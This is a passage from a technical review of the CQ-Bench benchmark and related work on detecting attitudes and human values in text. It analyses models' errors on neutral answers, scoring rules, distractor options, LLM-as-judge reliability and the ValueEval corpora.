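The first drop, from 0.911 to 0.811, is larger than guessing among three options instead of two would explain. Suppose o3-mini could identify the right answer for some stories and guessed at random on the rest. To score 0.911 with two options, it would have to identify about 82% of the answers and guess half of the others correctly. With three options, it would guess a third of the others correctly, and its score would fall only to about 0.88. It seems instead to have chosen "neither" for some stories in which it could identify the right side when it had to pick one.

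The second drop gives an estimate of how o3-mini did on the neutral questions alone. About a third of the social questions have "neither" as the correct answer. If accuracy on the other two thirds stayed at 0.811, then

accuracy on neutral questions = (0.700 − 2/3 × 0.811) / (1/3) ≈ 0.48

The estimate depends somewhat on the exact share of neutral questions. It would be 0.44 if 30% were neutral and 0.50 if 36% were. Either way, o3-mini did better on them than the 0.33 expected from guessing, but much worse than on the other questions. If a third of the 213 questions in the social set are neutral, o3-mini got about 27 of the 142 "agree" and "disagree" questions wrong and about 37 of the 71 neutral ones, so the neutral questions accounted for more than half of its errors.

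It sometimes chose "neither" when the characters had taken a side, but more often assigned them a side when they were supposed to have none. Telling a model to be more or less cautious would tend to reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

### Are the models at fault, or the stories?

Models miss some attitudes that people can find. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, counts 2,030 errors in which a model took a factual or statistical statement literally and called it neutral, although the writer was using it to argue a point. It lists another 813 cases in which models missed implicit criticism. CQ-Bench contains many indirect statements like these because its rewriting step replaced stated opinions with anecdotes. For example, a reader who takes "He's forty-one" only as a statement of a man's age will conclude that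 Marta has no view.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, found that models make different kinds of errors depending on how indirect a text is. They rated texts on seven features, including whether the target is named and how much of the stance is implied. With direct texts, models tended to see opposition that wasn't there. With the most indirect ones, they increasingly answered "none". In one set of tweets, this was the wrong answer for 68 of the 87 most indirect messages of opposition. In VAST, another collection, "none" was usually right, because people had given that label to 250 of the 288 most indirect texts, which contained too little evidence of a stance. Niu and Zhang's tests included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which were also evaluated on CQ-Bench.

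A neutral answer option can work if the stories are clear enough. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, wrote stories in which one character moves an object that another likes or dislikes, and asked whether the second character would feel positive, neutral or negative about it. People had a macro-F1 of 0.862, while GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, had 0.544. The models analysed in the paper often failed to recognise neutral attitudes, partly because they tended to assume that the second character minded if the first was inconsiderate, even when the move did him no harm. These stories are simpler than CQ-Bench's, and *OpenToM* deliberately sharpens the contrast between what a character likes and what happens to him.

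Part of the difficulty probably also comes from the stories themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the story-writing model sometimes fails to distinguish between fine shades of opinion, which makes the intended attitude hard for people to detect too. This problem seems hard to avoid. A traveller who thinks the government should "probably" be allowed to film people in public and one who thinks it "definitely" should might both tell the same story about a stolen bicycle and a camera. A reader would have to guess which adverb each traveller would choose in a survey.

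*IssueBench* avoided this problem by defining its degrees by what the text contains. A text is "mostly pro" rather than "only pro" if it briefly mentions the other side. With that rule, two annotators disagreed on only 14 of 500 texts, which shows that people can agree about degrees when the text itself contains the difference between them.

Neutrality poses a similar problem because it covers several situations. Priya might say that she can see both sides of the argument about Marta's brother, shrug and say that it's his money, or change the subject without revealing her opinion. In a story about a group, half the members might agree and half disagree. A reader could reasonably record any of these as "neither agree nor disagree", and a story writer told to convey that attitude could produce any of them.

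*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) shows how badly scores can mislead when a label is ambiguous in this way. It audits NormAd-ETI, which asks whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a particular culture and uses "neutral" for stories to which the cultural norm doesn't apply. Given the specific rule, GPT-5.6 recognised 71.8% of the neutral cases. Given only the name of the country, it recognised 1.0% of them, but still 96.5% of the "yes" cases. Gemini 3.8 fell from 84.1% to zero on the neutral cases. These drops are weak evidence that the models can't understand neutrality, because "yes" can be a sensible answer to a neutral story. If a guest does something harmless that no custom covers, it is reasonable to call the behaviour acceptable, but the answer key counts that as wrong.

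In *PolitiSky24* (2025), a collection of posts from the social network Bluesky, a model identified 91.4% of users who opposed a target but only 66.8% of those who took neither side. An error analysis attributed 32.9% of the model's mistakes to poor reasoning and 24.6% to the inherent subjectivity of the judgement. No one has published a similar breakdown for CQ-Bench. A blind check of its neutral questions by several people would show how much of the error comes from the stories.

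o3-mini could not have scored 0.911 with two options unless the social stories usually showed which side the characters were on. Writing and rewriting the stories mostly preserves the direction of an attitude, but often not its strength, and possibly not neutrality.

### Newer models on related material

The best available evidence on 2026 models comes from ordinary stance detection. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the English texts of VAST and on a set of Chinese conversations, in which the model has to judge the last speaker's stance. They report F1 for each answer, on a scale of 0 to 100:

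| Material | Model | Against | Favour | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single texts | GPT-5.6 | 78.3 | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| Single texts | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| Conversations | GPT-5.6 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 58.7 |
| Conversations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 64.0 |

Neutral was the easiest label for both models in single texts but by far the hardest in conversations. The label covers texts unrelated to the target, which are presumably easy to spot when they stand alone. In a conversation that is about the target throughout, the model has to decide whether each reply takes a side.

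GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the 2,584 conversations. It confused favour with opposition in only 35 of them, and the other 95% involved the neutral answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, 86% of errors involved the neutral answer. These much newer models therefore show a weakness similar to the one o3-mini showed in early 2025, although the tests are too different to compare scores directly. Li and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning and gave these two models many conversations at once, so both might do better under other conditions.

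Both models did worse when the target was a full claim, as most CQ-Bench statements are, than when it was a noun phrase (70.7 against 78.0 for GPT-5.6). GPT-5.6's score also fell from 79.7 on conversations of two turns to 68.2 on those with six or more, which are closer in length to a CQ-Bench story.

### Topics and individual characters

Liu and colleagues also compared topics. These are the scores of four general-purpose models from 2024, prompted to reason step by step:

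| Model | Political | Social | Ethical | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.781 | 0.709 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.649 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.631 |

Three of the four models scored lowest on the religious stories. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3, scored even lower on the ethical stories than on the religious ones. With 200 to 400 questions per topic, chance can move a score by about five or six points either way. GPT-4o-mini's 16-point gap between political and religious stories is too large to be due to chance, but its gap between political and social stories could be due to chance.

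The rewriting may have weakened the evidence in these stories more than in the others, so the results don't show that models understand religion poorly. The topics also differ in their possible answers, and so in how often a guess is right. A score of 0.75 on questions with two answers and a score of 0.67 on questions with three are both about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Some much smaller models did worst on the social stories, where one scored 0.239, below the 0.33 expected from guessing. A score that low suggests trouble with following instructions rather than with any particular topic.

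The stories with differing characters ought to be a stricter test of reading, because a general impression of the group's mood won't help. However, Liu and colleagues didn't check these stories for consistency. If a story is meant to show Raj disagreeing that work is a duty but has him praise his cousin for never missing a shift, the test still treats "disagree" as the correct answer. An error on this set is therefore harder to interpret than one on the main set. In the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 rarely reversed a speaker's stance, which suggests that keeping track of who holds which view is no longer the main obstacle for strong models.

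### Choosing the answers and the scoring

Two possible answers are enough to test whether a model can tell which side a character is on, and they suit the stories best. But o3-mini already scored 0.911 with two answers, so errors in the answer key would soon limit a stronger model's score. The test would then need harder stories or a more carefully checked key. Finer degrees of attitude are worth keeping only if the story writer has a rule for showing them, as in *IssueBench*, and if human readers can identify them.

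Leaving out the neutral answer can make a model look better. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), a model trained to predict individual Americans' survey answers did worst on "neutral", and its F1 rose considerably once the neutral cases were removed. But people are often undecided, and a model that assigns everyone a side would misread them, so it is better to keep the neutral answer and separate it from missing evidence. *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021) has different labels for tweets that are mixed about a politician, are neutral, or don't mention the politician. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a model that checks conversations must decide whether someone's stance on a norm can be judged confidently before deciding whether the person follows it. CQ-Bench could add "the story doesn't show this" as an answer and report accuracy for each answer separately.

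The remaining choice is whether a near miss deserves some credit. Amigó and Mizzaro (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, point out that precision and recall ignore the order of the answers, while average error assumes that the distances between them are known. An invented example with the question about filming in public places shows why both matter. There are eight stories, two for each of the four answers. All three models answer without fail, but in different ways:

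- Model A always gets the side right, and gets the strength right in half of the stories.
- Model B is exactly right in half of the stories, one for each answer. In the others it picks the mirror image, such as "definitely should" for "definitely should not".
- Model C answers "probably should" every time without reading anything.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
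| Lose a third of a point per step | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half a point for the right side with the wrong strength | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Exact scoring gives A and B the same score, although B often reverses people's opinions. Scoring by distance separates them but gives C the same score as B, because an answer near the middle is never far wrong. It also treats "probably should not" and "probably should" as adjacent answers, although they are on opposite sides of the question. The half-point rule ranks the three models sensibly.

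Partial credit is riskier on a scale of "agree", "neither" and "disagree". If "neither" earned half a point whenever the characters had taken a side, a model that always chose it would score about 0.67 on the social stories without reading them, nearly as high as o3-mini's 0.700.

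## Choosing values from a list and extracting them without one

In attitude detection, the statement identifies the topic, but in CQ-Bench's other two tasks, the model has to find the topic as well. For value selection, Liu and colleagues give it a story and 15 candidate values, such as "Work is a duty towards society – agree". They tell it how many of the 15 are the story's assigned values, and it has to copy those out. For value extraction, it gets no candidates and has to state the values in its own words.

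### What a value selection score means

Precision and recall are the same in value selection, because the model picks exactly as many values as there are to find. Suppose a story has four right answers and the model picks four options, three of them right. Its precision is 3/4 because it picked four, and its recall is 3/4 because there were four to find. In general, with X right answers, X picks and h hits:

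precision = recall = h / X, so F1 = h / X

F1 is then the share of the right answers that the model found. The three measures differ only if the model picks too many or too few options, or writes something that isn't on the list.

A guesser does fairly well on this task. The 500 stories in the main set have 2,099 right answers, or about 4.2 per story. Someone who picked 4.2 of 15 options at random would find 4.2/15 of the right answers on average, for a score of about 0.28. These are the scores of some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested:

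| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.421 | 0.274 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.515 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.639 | 0.576 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.633 | 0.717 |
| o3-mini | 0.759 | 0.779 |
| o1 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.780 | 0.819 |

The three human participants averaged 0.768, and the best models scored four or five points higher. Because the participants read only 25 stories, this lead doesn't show that the models are better than people, but the best models were at about the human level by early 2025. At the bottom of the table, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.421, which is only about a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

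Llama 3.2 3B scored no better than random guessing when it answered directly, and only 0.1 when it reasoned first. Poor comprehension can't explain the lower score, because picking the right number of options at random would still score about 0.28. To do reliably worse, the model would have to recognise the right answers and avoid them. More likely, many of its answers weren't valid. It had to work through several steps and then copy out whole options, including the dash between statement and attitude. Liu and colleagues often found random values or irrelevant phrases instead of options in the output of Qwen 7B, whose score also fell. If Llama's valid picks were at least as good as guesses, they made up at most about a third of the required answers (0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36).

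A score like this is mostly evidence of how well a model follows instructions. Test builders can separate that from how well it understands values by reporting the share of valid answers and scoring those answers separately.

### Telling the model how many to pick

Liu and colleagues tell the model that the conversation contains four values, so it doesn't have to decide when to stop. A reader of a real conversation isn't given the number, and there is good evidence that models have difficulty with this decision. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions with several right answers each, on subjects such as law, news and biomedicine. No model picked the right number of options on more than 48% of the questions, and nearly all tended to pick too few.

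In a further experiment by Xu and colleagues, three models got 33.0% of questions entirely right when they were not told how many answers were right, and 53.95% when they were. Precision hardly changed (84.6% against 83.3%), so the models improved mainly by leaving out fewer right options, rather than by getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. Telling them only the average number of right answers across the whole test lowered the score to 27.3%.

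The published CQ-Bench scores therefore probably overstate how well the same models would do if they had to decide how many values a story conveys. Researchers could easily test this with the same stories and options. Precision and recall could then differ, which would make them informative. A model that picked only two of four right answers, and no wrong ones, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5. Those two scores would describe its cautious selection much better than its F1 of 0.67.

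### Wrong options that are easy to reject

Liu and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the values that a story was not meant to convey. They excluded the opposite of any assigned value that a character contradicted.

Wrong options drawn at random are mostly about subjects the story never mentions. If a story is about work, bribery and prayer, a reader can dismiss an option about hunting without thinking about anyone's attitude. A model could therefore score fairly well just by matching topics. To measure how well, a simple program could pick the options closest in meaning to the story's text, much as Liu and colleagues measured how closely each rewritten speech resembled its value. If that program scored 0.6, a model's 0.8 would look less impressive.

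Harder wrong options would test more of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For the lunch scene, where the right answer is that work is a duty towards society, a test builder could choose from these:

| Wrong option | What a reader has to do to reject it |
|---|---|
| Work is a duty towards society – disagree | Work out which side the speakers are on |
| People who don't work turn lazy – agree | Notice that Daniel's reason is what his father owed the town |
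| If women go to work, the children will suffer – agree | Avoid assuming that people with one traditional view hold the others |

Models did make mistakes of this sort when the random draw allowed it. In one story, a character called Harold is shocked that people use animals for entertainment. The right answer was disagreement with the statement that using animals in zoos and circuses is ethical. One model instead chose disagreement with a ban on hunting for sport. That answer matched the story's general topic, animals, but not the specific issue of using them for entertainment. It also gave Harold the wrong position, since someone who opposes a hunting ban usually favours hunting. The double negative may have contributed to this second error.

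In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu and colleagues measured this kind of difficulty by having a program rate how similar each question's wrong options were to its right ones. They then sampled questions from across the range of similarity. Breaking down CQ-Bench scores in the same way would show whether models do worse as the wrong options become more similar to the right ones.

But a wrong option close to the right one is also more likely to be true. Marta's "He's forty-one" could easily come from someone who thinks that idleness makes people lazy. Liu and colleagues checked that each story conveyed its assigned values, but a story that passed could also convey other values on the list. This risk is small when the wrong options are random but serious when they are chosen for being close to the right one, so people would need to check the wrong options too. For *SATA-BENCH*, three annotators reviewed every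 question left after the earlier filtering, and Xu and colleagues dropped those on which the three couldn't agree.

### Easier and harder topics

The single-topic stories have different numbers of right answers, so guessing succeeds more often on some topics than on others. The guessing column below shows the average number of right answers per story divided by 15.

| Topic | Guessing | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
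|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.23 | 0.640 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| Social | 0.19 | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.715 |
| Political | 0.27 | 0.560 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Religious | 0.22 | 0.398 | 0.466 | 0.516 |

All three models did best on ethical values and worst on religious ones, and adjusting for chance doesn't change the order. DeepSeek-V3 got about 76% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the ethical stories, 65% on the social, 58% on the political and 38% on the religious. If the two religious counts in the published data are swapped, as seems likely, guessing on that topic would score 0.28 and the 38% figure would be lower.

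DeepSeek-V3's ethical score is surprising because it did worst on ethical stories in attitude detection. Political stories were its best topic in attitude detection but only its third best in this task. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can easily tell where people stand politically but have trouble identifying which political question is being discussed, while they easily identify the question in ethical stories.

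The choice of wrong options might also explain part of this. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they drew them from the same topic as the story. If they did, the options would be much more alike than in the main set. The religious set has only 23 statements, so a list of 15 religious values would include well over half of them, and a model would have to tell apart several similar beliefs about God and prayer. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on all four topics than on the main set (0.819), which fits with harder options, although the gap on the ethical stories was only 0.004.

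### Extracting values without a list

For value extraction, Liu and colleagues first have the model summarise what a story conveys about a broad topic, such as religion or politics. They then ask it for ten values, each a complete sentence about a single theme. The model still gets some help, because the topics cover all the assigned values. They also give it a few sample values, and two of these (that work is a duty towards society and that voters are bribed) match statements in CQ-Bench.

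Since the same value can be worded in many ways, a program can't score the answers by comparing strings. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge instead. It compares the tested model's ten values with the assigned ones and gives each assigned value 1 point if the ten fully express it, 0.5 if they partly express it, and 0 if they don't mention it. The score is the average of these points. If a story has five assigned values and GPT-4o gives them 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

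Several quite different performances produce that number:

| Fully found | Partly found | Missed | Score | Share fully found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Liu and colleagues intend half a point for an answer that covers the right topic in too little detail. Their instructions to GPT-4o don't cover answers that get the topic right but the attitude backwards. Suppose a model writes of the lunch scene that nobody owes society their labour. One grader might give it nothing, since Daniel thinks the opposite, while another might give it half a point for identifying the topic. Under the second reading, a model that identified every topic but reversed every attitude would score 0.5, which is close to the published scores.

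The score also measures only recall. The model writes ten values, but a story in the main set has only about four in its answer key, so usually more than half of the list has no effect on the score. Those values could be sensible or invented, and GPT-4o couldn't tell which because it isn't given the story. A model therefore isn't penalized for including a few popular opinions in every answer, or for copying the sample values from its instructions. If both samples are among the 50 statements of the main set, each appears in about one story in ten, so copying them would raise a score only slightly, but that increase would have nothing to do with reading the story.

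### Extraction scores

Liu and colleagues tested four models on value extraction in full and two more on 25 stories:

| Model | Stories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Full set | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full set | 0.602 |
| Qwen 32B | Full set | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full set | 0.704 |
| o1 | 25 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 0.736 |

Chance could move a score on 500 stories by roughly 0.02 in either direction, and a score on 25 stories by roughly 0.08. DeepSeek-V3's lead over the other three fully tested models would therefore probably hold on a new set of similar stories. It is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 is better than DeepSeek-V3.

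Qwen 32B scored higher than o3-mini on this task, although o3-mini did better on the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that current ways of prompting models to reason work better when there are options to choose from. Another possible explanation is that recall-only scoring favours a model whose ten values cover a wide range over one that writes several precise variations on the story's main theme.

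No human score exists for this task, which makes the results hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues take scores of about 0.6 as a sign that open-ended cultural reasoning is difficult, but people might score no higher. When a story has lost its only clear reference to bribery, a human reader would miss that value too. People asked for ten values might also phrase them in ways that GPT-4o marks as incomplete.

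### When a model can grade the answers

To check GPT-4o's grading, Liu and colleagues had people grade the answers for 25 stories in the same way. They report an agreement of 0.864 between GPT-4o and the human graders but don't name the statistic. If it is raw agreement, GPT-4o and the human graders differed on about one value in seven, and some of their agreement was due to chance. If it is a kappa, the match was very good. In either case, the figure needs to be compared with how often two people would have given the same grades.

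Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, using a modest number of annotated examples. They leave out each annotator in turn and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. The method requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement, so different people can label different items as long as each item has at least three human labels.

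Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%. To allow for chance, the model has to meet this limit in only about 95% of the samples. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the model may add up to 0.04, so alpha after the swap must be at least 0.56.

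Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% with the best prompt for each. Success depended mainly on the task. Every model tested on the CEBaB texts passed, but none passed on a collection of texts about loneliness, even though the human annotators' alpha of 0.90 indicates that the task was clear to them. A judge that works well elsewhere may fail at grading values, so each benchmark needs its own check.

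Such a check would take little grading for CQ-Bench. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, and 25 stories supply roughly 105 assigned values, each of which three people would have to grade. The test makes sense only if the graders agree to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

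A judge can also be more reliable for ranking systems overall than for ranking them on a single query. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied a scoring method very similar to CQ-Bench's. Systems wrote long answers to search queries, and GPT-4o graded whether each answer contained each expected fact fully, partly or not at all. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When GPT-4o both wrote the list of facts and graded the answers, its overall ranking of systems had a tau of 0.887 with a ranking based on human grading against human-edited facts. The average tau on individual queries was only 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o graded against the human-edited facts, which is closer to CQ-Bench, where the answer key is fixed. By analogy, GPT-4o's grades on CQ-Bench are probably much more reliable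 for ranking models than for judging how a model read a particular story.

GPT-4o also chose the middle grade, "partial support", much more often than people did. On the same answers and facts, human assessors chose partial support 6.6% of the time and full support 35.6%, while GPT-4o chose them 18.7% and 27.2% of the time. If partial support earns half a point, as in CQ-Bench, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.389 for the assessors and 0.366 for GPT-4o. If only full support counts, they are 0.356 and 0.272. Half points can therefore keep a judge's average close to the human average even when the two disagree on many individual grades, so CQ-Bench's averages may be more trustworthy than a count of fully expressed values would be.

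### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If a judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates: sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For a judge that only says yes or no, the correction is:

true score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

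In one of their examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this judge gives a model 0.6, the model's true score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.5. The judge's mistakes also narrow the gaps between scores, so two models with true scores of 0.5 and 0.7 would get 0.6 and 0.72. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

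The correction needs a fair amount of human grading. With 105 human-graded values, half of them correct, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a range of roughly 0.38 to 0.62 around the corrected score of 0.5, even before allowing for the limited number of stories. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected scores become unstable when the human-graded set is small, and that diagnosing a poor judge doesn't repair it.

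A judge's mistakes can depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that check answers against a list of separate criteria, as GPT-4o does here. Even when a program could verify the criteria, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if the judge had written that answer. On a test of medical conversations, self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

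*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) did not find this effect. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's answers against a rubric, and each judge's average scores for the two models differed by at most 0.012. But with only one model from each company, the experiment couldn't separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

On CQ-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and o1 have the three lowest extraction scores, even though the judge is GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. With a neutral judge, the gap between them and the DeepSeek models might be larger, but it would be unlikely to reverse.

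### Counting invented values

Measuring precision against the answer key would be an unfair way to penalise a model for inventing values, because the key lists only the values assigned to each story. If a story has about four assigned values and the model has to write ten, a model that found all four and put each in one sentence would still have a precision of only about 0.4. The other six might be good readings, since any conversation of 500 to 900 words conveys more than its author planned. For example, a reader would be right to say that the lunch scene also suggests that an education creates a debt and that a man without a job is an embarrassment at parties, although nobody assigned those values.

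It is better to check each extracted value against the story. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that scored automatically written news reports in this way. Precision was the share of a report's sentences that the cited articles supported, recall was the share of expected facts that the report covered, and F1 combined the two. A sentence with only partial support counted as unsupported because there was no way to know which part was unfounded.

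The method would separate models that now look identical on CQ-Bench. Suppose two models each have a recall of 0.6 and write ten values per story, but the story supports nine of the first model's values and four of the second's. Their F1 scores would be 0.72 and 0.48. Asking models to quote the lines behind each value, much as Lawrie and colleagues required citations, would make the checking faster.

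People would still have to do much of the judging. In the news competition, an error left 7,961 of the 25,032 judgements of support without human labels, so GPT-5 Mini supplied them. On a sample that people had also judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. Whether a conversation supports a value is usually less definite than whether a newspaper article supports a factual claim, and readers can reasonably disagree about it, so a model judge may well do worse on CQ-Bench.

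The answer key would also need to allow for good readings that nobody assigned. Pradeep and colleagues distinguish "vital" facts, which a good answer must include, from "okay" facts, which are worth including but not essential. Their main score counts only the vital ones. CQ-Bench could treat the assigned values as vital and any other value that several readers found in the story as okay, so that a model's score would not suffer whether it named that value or left it out. A model could still keep its precision high by writing platitudes that fit almost any conversation, such as that friends should listen to each other, but its recall would fall because it would miss the assigned values.

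## Naming the value behind a statement or short text

CQ-Bench's value extraction lets a model word its answers freely, which makes them hard to grade. Other researchers fix the list of values in advance, usually taking it from Schwartz, and ask which of those values a sentence or short text expresses. The answer is then a label such as "security", which a program can score. But most of these texts come from real people, so someone has to label them afterwards, and broad values overlap far more than survey statements do.

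### Values behind arguments

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) built the first collection of arguments labelled with the values behind them. It has 5,270 short arguments, of which 5,020 come from an American dataset and the rest from African, Chinese and Indian websites. Three crowdworkers judged each argument against 54 values, such as "have good health" and "be just". For each value, they imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether the value might be the reply. For example, they assigned the values of having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible to an argument that austerity will reduce a country's deficit.

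The crowdworkers reached an average alpha of 0.49. Kiesel and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once. They then trained BERT, an early language model, on some of the arguments and tested it on topics it hadn't seen. Its macro-F1 was 0.25, against 0.16 for a program that assigned every value to every argument. When the 54 values were merged into 20 categories, BERT scored 0.34 and the program scored 0.28. BERT did far better on a few values, reaching 0.81 on good health, perhaps because people who argue about health tend to use words like "doctor" and "disease", while fairness and responsibility have no such vocabulary.

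The group then turned the task into a competition called ValueEval, which it ran on arguments in 2023 and on longer texts in 2024.

### Tracing questionnaire items to values

Psychologists' questionnaires provide a different kind of label. An item such as "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" belongs to a scale named after the dimension it was designed to measure. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye et al., 2024) collects 453 such dimensions, many of them personality traits rather than values, from 44 questionnaires. In one of its tests, a model must name the three values most closely related to a given item.

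The six models tested named the right value with their first guess in 66% to 70% of cases, and within three guesses in 79% to 85%. These scores are high for a task with no list of values to choose from, but the marking was generous. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers and accepted any value "relevant" to the correct one, including narrower values, broader values and opposites. A model could answer "individualism" for an item about collectivism and be marked correct. This marking is defensible if the aim is to identify the topic, since questionnaires often measure a value through statements that reject it, but the scores don't show that a model knew whether a statement supported or rejected the value.

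GPT-4 Turbo wasn't a very reliable judge of relevance, either. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues had the models classify pairs of values as related or unrelated. With the better of two prompts, 17% of the pairs that GPT-4 Turbo called related were unrelated. Its mistakes may therefore be about as common as the failures it recorded. This could help explain why the six models scored so similarly, with the small Mistral 7B slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at three guesses. Questionnaire items are also unusually direct, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because their designers wanted respondents to understand them at once.

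### News and party manifestos

The texts in ValueEval'24 are much less direct. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, totaling 74,231 sentences. More than 70 scholars of values marked passages that referred to any of Schwartz's nineteen values and recorded whether the text presented the value as fulfilled or held back. The competing systems had to identify which values each sentence expressed.

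*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) paraphrases two of the sentences. One, from a news story, says that loud underwater noise harms marine animals, and its label is universalism (nature). The other, from a manifesto, says that an apprenticeship shouldn't rule out university, and its labels are achievement and self-direction (action).

These are some of the results that Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024) presented in *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)*:

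| System | Text used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, reading sentences in sequence | Original languages | 0.39 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, several models combined | Original languages | 0.35 |
| DeBERTa | English translation | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa | English translation | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, without training on the task | English translation | 0.25 |
| BERT baseline | English translation | 0.24 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.06 |

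All the systems in the table except GPT-4o are small models that the teams trained on the labelled sentences, so the table is limited evidence of what a leading model of 2026 could do. However, raising the scores has not been easy in later work.

### Why the scores are so low

Macro-F1 counts all nineteen values equally, but societal security appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in only 0.2%. The part of the corpus that the organisers kept for testing has 14,569 sentences, so about 1,250 of them should express societal security and about 29 humility. Suppose a system finds half the sentences that express each value and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

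| | Societal security | Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the value | 1,253 | 29 |
| Found | 626 | 15 |
| False alarms | 133 | 145 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The system is equally good at spotting both values, but its F1 for humility is a quarter of its F1 for the other value. Rare values are also harder to learn. The training sentences probably contain only about 90 examples of humility, and one team left that value out. GPT-4o, which didn't depend on those examples, detected humility better than any other system.

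Another difficulty is that most teams classified each sentence on its own, while the annotators had marked passages in whole texts. A manifesto might describe people waiting two years for an operation and continue, "We will put an end to this." A reader can recognize personal security as the value in that sentence only after reading the one before it. Only the winning team used the order of the sentences, which may account for some of its lead over the runner-up.

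Yeste and Rosso explain that the labels omit many secondary values by design, because curators kept only the dominant values of each sentence. A system that also detects a concern for personal security in the sentence about apprenticeships may be right, but the scoring counts this as an error.

The annotators also found the task hard. Yeste and Rosso report an agreement (alpha) of 0.486, while the organisers' overview reports 0.546. Both figures were measured before curators reviewed the labels, so the final labels should be somewhat better. Each language had its own team of annotators, and their habits seem to have differed. They found a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French ones. A system that reads the original text can learn that Hebrew sentences usually have a label and French ones usually don't. Translation into English removes most of that clue, so the two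 highest scores may partly reflect knowledge of the annotators' habits rather than of values.

### A balanced test in Russian

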